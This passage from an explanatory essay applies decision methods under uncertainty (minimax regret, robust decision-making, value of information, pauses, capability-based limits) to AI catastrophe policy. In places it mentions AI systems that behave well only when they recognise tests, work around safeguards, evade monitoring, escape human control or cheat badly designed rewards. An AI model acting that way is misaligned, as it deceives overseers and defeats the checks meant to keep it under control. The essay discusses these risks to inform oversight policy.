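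The result suggests that a regulator might take safety tests of uncertain quality seriously but draw weaker conclusions from them than the developer does. But it assumes that signals are never systematically misleading. An AI system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would violate that assumption, and more tests of the same kind could then make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

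### Use in policy

Planners of long-lived infrastructure use minimax regret, sometimes calling it "least worst regret". National Grid in the United Kingdom has used it to help decide which electricity network reinforcements to start each year. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of candidate policies across 100 versions of a model and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

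Little or no published work seems to apply minimax regret directly to AI policy. Tokson argues from maximin in Lawfare, and Sunstein also concentrates on maximin when he discusses AI. Dominitz and Manski discuss minimax regret and superintelligence together, but they ask whether AI will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses the rule to train AI agents, which has no bearing on how much risk a government should accept.

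Minimax regret requires an estimate of how well each policy would do in each scenario. Climate researchers can get these estimates from models that connect emissions, temperatures and economic losses. Applying the method to AI policy would be harder than the climate study because analysts would have to supply many of the figures by judgement, including the benefits of development and the effect of each safeguard.

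## Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, is useful when an analysis rests on many judgements. Analysts test each policy under a very large number of combinations of assumptions to look for those that could make it fail. They usually want a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, under most of the combinations.

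### The procedure

Analysts usually forecast first and choose afterwards. They agree on probabilities for what may happen, then calculate which option is best. Robust decision-making reverses the order, starting with the options and asking what would have to be true for each to fail:

1. List the options, the outcomes people care about and the uncertain factors, and build a model that connects them.
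2. Run every option through many combinations of values for the uncertain factors. Each combination is called a future.
3. Search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds. This step is known as scenario discovery.
4. Compare the trade-offs between options under those conditions.
5. Revise the options to deal with their failures and test them again, including in futures chosen to break the new versions.

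Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. One reason is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy itself. This has happened with AI, where much of the argument about regulation has become an argument about p(doom).

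### Testing the three options

Suppose an option passes in the running example if its regret is at most 5, meaning its expected loss is within 5 units of the best option's. When only p varies, Continue passes if p is at most about 11%, Safeguards if p is between 0.1% and about 43%, and Halt if p is at least about 29%. Safeguards therefore passes over most of the range, although it is the best option only when p is between 4% and 36%.

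The method is more useful when several factors vary at once. Suppose p is 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%; the safeguards remove 10%, 50% or 80% of the risk; and a halt gives up benefits worth 10, 30 or 60. These values combine into 54 futures. The Safeguards option passes in 44 of them, Continue in 34 and Halt in 15.

Safeguards fails in ten futures. In eight of these, p is at least 25% and either the safeguards remove only a tenth of the risk or a halt gives up only 10. Only two futures in which Safeguards does not fail fit that description, so it is a fairly accurate summary of when Safeguards fails. If p might be 25% or more, a government should therefore find out how well the safeguards work and how much a halt would give up.

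The next step is to revise the option. Suppose engineers could design stronger safeguards that cost 6 and remove 80% of the risk. With the other figures back at their original values, these safeguards would pass the test at probabilities from about 0.8% to 50%. They would fail only at the bottom of the range, where they lose up to 5.9 more than the best option. The original safeguards fail at the top, by up to 10.5. The test doesn't determine which failure matters more, so the decision-maker still has to weigh a small but likely waste against a larger loss if the risk is high.

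### Water planning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2012 the seven states that share the river and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, completed a study that used robust decision-making to plan as far as 2060. They combined many possible river flows with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 possible futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

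The study found that, under existing management, the downstream states' supply was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Scenario discovery had reduced thousands of simulations to these two conditions, which planners could watch for.

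The study then compared packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In futures with declining supply, the packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. According to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River*, the study showed that even aggressive measures could reduce the vulnerabilities by perhaps only 50%.

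The reservoirs have since reached historic lows. In its draft plan for the years after 2026, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation admits that the measures of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the decline. It compares five options and warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs. Some experts told Aspen Journalism that the proposed cuts are too small under some scenarios (*Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*).

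When the draft appeared in January 2026, the bureau had no preferred option because the states and other water users had not reached a consensus, even though it had held more than 100 meetings and built an online tool that let anyone design a strategy. Supporters of robust decision-making hope that people who disagree about forecasts can still agree on a decision, but the remaining dispute seems to be largely about who should give up water, and testing more futures can't settle that. AI policy may run into the same difficulty, since a restriction that is robust for society can still badly hurt one company or country.

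### How tolerance and sampling change the result

The share of futures in which an option passes depends on how close to the best option it has to be and on how analysts choose the futures. In the running example, they could spread their values of p evenly from 0.1% to 50%, or evenly by order of magnitude, so that as many values fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The table gives the share of futures in which each option passes when only p varies.

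| Tolerance | Spread of futures | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 of the best | Evenly in p | 21% | 85% | 41% |
| Within 5 of the best | By order of magnitude | 75% | 97% | 9% |
| Within 2 of the best | Evenly in p | 13% | 75% | 33% |
| Within 2 of the best | By order of magnitude | 68% | 54% | 7% |

With a tolerance of 5, Safeguards ranks first under either method, but the order of Continue and Halt depends on the method. With a tolerance of 2 and futures spread by order of magnitude, Continue ranks first. A tolerance of 30 is too generous to separate Safeguards from Halt, because both pass in every future.

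Counting futures also implicitly weights the possible values of p, even when an analyst declines to put a probability on catastrophe and reports only that an option passes in 85% of futures. If every future counts equally, spacing the values of p evenly gives an average p of 25%, while spacing them evenly by order of magnitude gives 8%.

The Bureau of Reclamation faces the same problem on the Colorado River. In its 2026 analysis, it tests each option on 400 possible sequences of river flows rather than using probabilities, because scientists have no agreed way to assign them to future flows. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how analysts took 200 sequences from three existing sets, then used an algorithm to add 200 that differed as much as possible from those already included. Before drawing on one source of 5,600 sequences, they removed 996 very wet ones,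 because they doubted such high flows and didn't want them to make the whole sample wetter.

That may well have been right, but it was a judgement about which futures are likely. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, another study of the river basin, warns that such choices can affect which policies look most robust. It warns particularly about the common practice of sampling every factor evenly and independently. Analysts can't avoid choosing a sample, but they can repeat the test with several samples and report any change in the ranking.

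### Robust satisficing

The rule behind the pass mark is called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as an alternative to maximising expected utility for people facing severe uncertainty. Under this rule, people ask what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Lempert and colleagues, more cautiously, accept expected utility when the risks are well defined and say that their method reveals the main trade-offs but does not determine the best strategy.

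*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether robust satisficing can stand on its own as a rule for choosing. If it is only a rule of thumb, they argue, it needs a record of good results. Nobody has yet seen the long-term results of decisions made with it, so the case for it has to rest on principle.

An option that is best on the preferred estimate can be disastrous on other estimates that the evidence allows. Maximality and maxmin have a related weakness, because a single extreme estimate can determine their results. Robust satisficing also takes account of moderate estimates, by counting the estimates on which an option does well enough.

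Mogensen and Thorstad ask how to count the probability functions in a set that contains infinitely many. Some measure has to give a weight to each part of the set. If that measure is a probability, it implies a single overall probability of catastrophe, which the method was meant to avoid.

They suggest a possible reply, which is that the measure would be a probability only if exactly one function in the set were correct. Someone who thinks the evidence supports the whole set, rather than any one function in it, can weigh parts of the set without saying how likely each is to be right. But researchers in this field often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one future will happen.

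Requiring an option only to be good enough helps avoid a problem with an older rule by Martin Starr, which favours the option that is *best* on the largest share of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule to an election in which each voter names one candidate, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Similar candidates can split the vote in the first kind of election but usually not in the second. In the running example, Safeguards is best over 64% of the range and Halt over 28%. If there were three slightly different versions of Safeguards, each best over a third of that 64%, each would get about 21% and Halt would win under Starr's rule.

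To keep this advantage, Mogensen and Thorstad want a fixed standard for what counts as good enough. The usual test is closeness to the best option, so adding an option can change how the existing ones rate, as it can under minimax regret. For example, the original safeguards are within 5 of the best option up to a p of 43%, but only up to about 18% when the stronger safeguards are available, although the original ones haven't changed. Lempert and colleagues prefer the usual test because leaders don't want to look foolish later for having missed a better choice. That concern is reasonable if a government could really adopt the new option.

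A fixed standard can be just as sensitive in other ways. Lowering the maximum acceptable expected loss from 30 to 29 changes Halt from passing at every p to passing at none, but only lowers the highest p at which Safeguards passes from 36% to 35%. Mogensen and Thorstad leave the general question open, since other voting methods might be better than approval voting and not need a pass mark.

A stronger objection is that counting passes ignores how badly an option fails. With a tolerance of 2 and futures spread by order of magnitude, robust satisficing favours Continue. But if we treat the same spread as probabilities, the average p is 8%, and Safeguards has an expected loss of 9 compared with 12 for Continue. The rule favours Continue because it passes more often, even though it can lose 45 more than the best option when it fails. That seems a serious fault when the risks are catastrophic.

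However, the procedure doesn't depend on the rule and can be used with expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. The study then mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and costs. A tax combined with subsidies was better than a tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or high. This is a switch point with two probabilities instead of one. Used this way, robust decision-making shows people which of their disagreements affect the choice.

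### Writing and pricing AI scenarios

A test can include only the futures that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main obstacle to analysing catastrophic AI risk, because many possible disasters have neither happened nor been imagined. It proposes that teams of writers produce detailed accounts of AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. Repeating the process would gradually reduce the number of disasters that no one has imagined.

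The model for this is a US government exercise that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time, the wind and the amount of explosive, and the insurers estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' medical costs.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare their process with estimates based only on past events. Under their assumptions, the process produces more complete and better calibrated estimates. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because underwriters can give little weight to a detailed story that turns out to be implausible.

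The comparison with terrorism supports only part of the proposal. The Atlanta exercise estimates what the insurers would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is. Insurers know a great deal about the cost of damaged buildings and interrupted business. They have no such experience with AI systems escaping human control, so their probabilities may be no better than those of other forecasters. The approach therefore seems better suited to severe but limited disasters than to extinction.

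The scenarios could be useful even without probabilities. Analysts could use them as futures in a robust decision-making exercise and ask whether a proposed safeguard would have prevented each disaster. If the safeguard failed in most of the scenarios for the same reason, its designers would know what to fix.

### Measures that both camps could support

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They say such policies exist, and they also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. One reader replied that a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

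Resilience measures, which help society withstand or recover from harm whatever its cause, are the most obvious candidates. Protecting hospitals and power grids better against hackers would also help against ordinary criminals, and detecting epidemics early would also help against natural diseases. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction, such as the superforecasters in the LEAP survey, may still want such protection because they expect smaller disasters.

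Someone who puts p at 0.1% will support a measure with no other benefits only if it is very cheap. In the running example, removing the whole risk is worth only 0.15 to that person, so removing a hundredth of it is worth 0.0015, or about $46 billion for the United States. That is still a large budget for research or testing, provided the money would actually remove a hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts p at 50% would support the same programme too, since it would be worth 500 times as much to her.

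Measures that both people prefer to doing nothing probably exist, but they may be far from enough if the high estimate is right. Suppose a package of them costs 0.02 and removes a fifth of the risk. Both people would support it, but at a p of 50% it would leave a 40% chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 60, twice that of Halt. The package alone stays within 5 units of the best of the three original options only up to a p of about 18%. Safeguards, which the person at 0.1% rejects, stays within that margin up to 43%.

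The two people could adopt the package together and still disagree about anything more expensive. With a 40% risk remaining, the worried person would still prefer Halt to Safeguards. She would change her mind only if the package cut the original risk by at least 28%, to 36% or less. The sceptic would accept a cost of at most 0.042 for a 28% cut, so for each percent of the risk removed, the package could cost at most a fortieth of what Safeguards costs.

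Resilience may also be least effective in the cases that worry her most. Secure computers and good hospitals would help against criminals who misuse AI and against many accidents, but they might do much less against a highly capable system that was deliberately working around them.

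## Waiting, learning and acting in stages

People who put p at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% can adopt cheap resilience measures together and postpone the decision about more expensive ones until they know more. The methods discussed so far mostly leave out this option because they assume that the decision-maker chooses only once. Whether she should wait depends on what she can expect to learn and what could go wrong in the meantime.

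### What an answer would be worth

Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Her best immediate choice is Safeguards, which loses 21.79 years of GDP on average. If she could first find out which figure is right, she would choose Continue at 0.1%, losing 0.15, and Halt at 50%, losing 30. Those losses average 15.08, so what economists call the value of information is about 6.7 years of GDP, before she subtracts the cost of getting it.

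The value is high because the best choice depends on which figure is right, and the wrong choice would lead to a large loss. If the possible values were 10% and 15%, she would choose Safeguards either way, so the answer would be worth nothing. If they were 3% and 5%, the answer would change her choice, but the loss from a mistake would be so small that the answer would be worth only about 0.4.

Research rarely gives a certain answer, though. Suppose a study points to the right figure 80% of the time. If it points to 50%, her estimate of p rises to about 40% and she switches to Halt. If it points to 0.1%, her estimate falls to about 10% and she keeps Safeguards. The study is worth 1.5, less than a quarter of what a certain answer would be worth. A study that is right less than about 72% of the time is worth nothing on its own, because she would choose Safeguards whatever the result.

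Learning also takes time. If she carries on as before while waiting for a definite answer, she may face some of the risk before the answer comes. Waiting is then better than choosing Safeguards now only if less than about 22% of the risk falls in that period. She could instead halt temporarily. The benefits she gives up by pausing matter only if p turns out to be 0.1%, since otherwise she would halt anyway, so the pause is worthwhile if those benefits are less than 13.4.

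### Steps that are hard to reverse

The ability to change course later has its own value, which economists call option value. Suppose the only options are to continue or to halt permanently, and they are equally good when p is 20%. Now add a pause that costs 3 and removes the risk while it lasts, after which the decision-maker knows whether p is 0.1% or 50%. The pause is better than a permanent halt unless she is already certain of the higher figure. It is also better than continuing at once if her average estimate of p is above about 3.2%. Adding the pause therefore lowers the highest average estimate at which she should continue at once from 20% to about 3.2%, even though AI is no more dangerous.

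An irreversible step should need a stronger justification than a reversible one. This counts equally against releasing a system that nobody could recall and imposing a ban that nobody could lift. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open, partly because technology often moves faster than law. Keeping options open can require a lot of work now, since a government without inspectors or legal powers can't act on what it learns later. Unsettled rules also have drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

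Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when some of the harm may be irreversible. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and the damage from these grows with its capabilities. If that disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology once:

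extra output now > rate at which disaster is expected × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being unable to switch back

Each year without a disaster makes a planner more confident that none is coming. In one numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' theorem, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Sectors with the least potential for damage adopt the new technology first, and adoption accelerates later. If the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years.

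A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. Rapid growth makes the potential damage grow faster too, and it puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. The slowdown takes time to appear. By the paper's formula, the first sectors adopt sooner at the higher growth rate, after about 9 years rather than 18. The slowdown also requires the damage to exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

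The model fits some AI risks better than others. It adds up the damage sector by sector, so keeping most sectors on the old technology protects them. That is reasonable for disinformation or unreliable software, but a system capable of killing everyone could do so even if only one company used it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast regardless of how many sectors adopt the new technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people about misuse and safe use, which might justify experiments in a few sectors. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety if the danger comes only with systems more capable than those already in use.

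Their argument for regulation depends less on these details. Firms bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt too early. A uniform tax would delay them, but it couldn't stop a sector from adopting early if its firms risk little themselves and could do great harm to others. A government could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, if it knows roughly which ones they are.

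### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom asks how long people should delay superintelligence if safety research steadily lowers the risk of launching it, but some people die of other causes during the delay. He counts only the interests of people alive today, as in his comparison of launching now with never launching. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch.

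The table applies those figures to a risk that falls by a fixed percentage each year, with no discounting of the future.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
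| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk justifies a longer delay, but both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk, while each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. If it falls by 90% a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, and further delay removes little risk. Intermediate rates justify the longest delays, because risk takes years to fall but each year's reduction is still large enough to be worth the wait.

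These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. With an initial risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the calculated best time to launch is after 14 years, when there is still a 69% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom finds that discounting the future lengthens the delay when the only benefit is longer life. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, because people are impatient for the improvement.

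He then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have AGI, he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. The case for developing it quickly largely depends on the assumption that safety progress will speed up once AGI exists.

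In a further version, the decision-maker doesn't know how risky the system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 10% risk fails 10% of the time. The best plan then makes the launch date depend on the results, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

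### What can go wrong with a pause

A pause may become permanent. Officials who must prove that AI is safe before lifting a ban may never be satisfied, and the companies and researchers who would have restarted the work may have moved on. In the running example, where p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, a pause that adds 3 to the loss and reveals p has an expected loss of 16.6, compared with 21.8 for choosing Safeguards now. The pause is still better unless the chance that it will wrongly become permanent exceeds about 39%. This threshold is so high only because the example assumes that the pause is certain to reveal p.

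Researchers may also learn too little from a pause. Bostrom's model suggests that they would learn less from a pause before AGI than from one after it, because they would not yet have the system they needed to study. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, so someone who accepts his view should either plan for a long slowdown or expect to resume with much of the risk remaining.

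But waiting for the real system could mean pausing too late. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could produce many rapid advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring was unlikely to keep up. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would have companies resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

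Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American systems. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. This suggests that American companies could delay for some months without losing their lead. The lead is less likely to survive the delay of many years that Lifland has in mind, which is why he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

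### Finding informative questions

A pause would be more useful if people knew beforehand which observations ought to change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding them that the Forecasting Research Institute tested. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. They then asked which earlier events would substantially change that probability, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

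Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer could be expected to change a forecaster's belief. The score depends on both the size of the change and the probability of the event.

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. An event that has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 5% changes it by 0.8 percentage points on average, counting the small fall if the event doesn't happen. An event that has a 0.1% chance and would raise her estimate to 50% changes it by only about 0.1 points on average. The study's formula is more elaborate, but it gives less weight to unlikely events in the same way.

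The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the researchers' questions were about nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that result could be due to chance.

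The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible. A question about whether AI systems would disempower people through administration by 2030, for example by freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. The best platform question scored 0.3%. The new questions are clearly better, but even the best would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

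The comparison has some weaknesses. It included only eight forecasters, and nobody knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted. The platforms also weren't trying to find questions that would predict extinction. The method is labor-intensive, with more than 20 interviews and a great deal of question writing.

The study measured changes in belief, but these matter to a decision-maker only if they cross a switch point. She would therefore want to score questions by how much the answers could reduce her expected loss, which depends on the available options as well as on p.

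The study also found tentative signs that experts and superforecasters learn from different events. Both groups considered concrete harms informative, but experts gave more weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Evidence of failed alignment might therefore alarm experts without changing superforecasters' estimates much. Visible harm is more likely to persuade both groups, but by then it may be late to act.

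### Limits that depend on what AI can do

People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still agree in advance on how to respond to specific observations. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and the limits could move as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold's requirement would focus on whether people can still monitor the system. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

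They suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. In his earlier post, Pachocki reported log-scale scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

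Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

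The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on the perplexity scale and o3 scored 0.902, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index of abilities after training. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage of training would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can lead a model to cheat.

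Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage and is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and audits by outsiders based inside the companies. More checks would make the limits harder to game, but developers would have to agree on what to do when the checks gave conflicting results.

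Choosing the threshold brings back much of the disagreement about risk. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity score. If so, nobody can say with much confidence that 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will want a limit well above the current scores, and someone who doesn't will want one far below them. (A stricter limit is a *higher* number, because perplexity falls as models improve.)

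The safety milestone is just as open to dispute. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman accept that applying shared standards will require some judgement. A company's existing thresholds can also need interpretation. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR, who read a METR report on Anthropic and thought the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

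A company that sets its own conditions can also decide when it has met them. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the original date or the work that justified the delay. Amodei's proposed legislation would address part of this problem. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The waiting period doesn't require anyone to estimate p, although people who disagree about p may well disagree about whether 90 days is enough.

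The running example suggests why agreement on triggers is difficult. Halt becomes the best option when p reaches 36%. To move someone there from 0.1%, an observation would have to be about 560 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Someone at 50% would already halt, and would want evidence of safety before allowing development to resume. The two might agree on what each test result means and still disagree about what should happen before any results come in. The first person would favor a rule that stops development after a warning, while the second would favor one that requires proof of safety before the next step.

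The sceptic and the worried person may still find a trigger for halting that they can both accept. If the sceptic thinks some alarming event has only a 0.1% chance of happening, agreeing to halt if it does has an expected cost of at most 0.03, a hundredth of the cost of Safeguards. That is low enough to be worth considering even at a p of 0.1%. The worried person would gain more from the agreement, but only if a recognisable warning came while people could still stop the AI.
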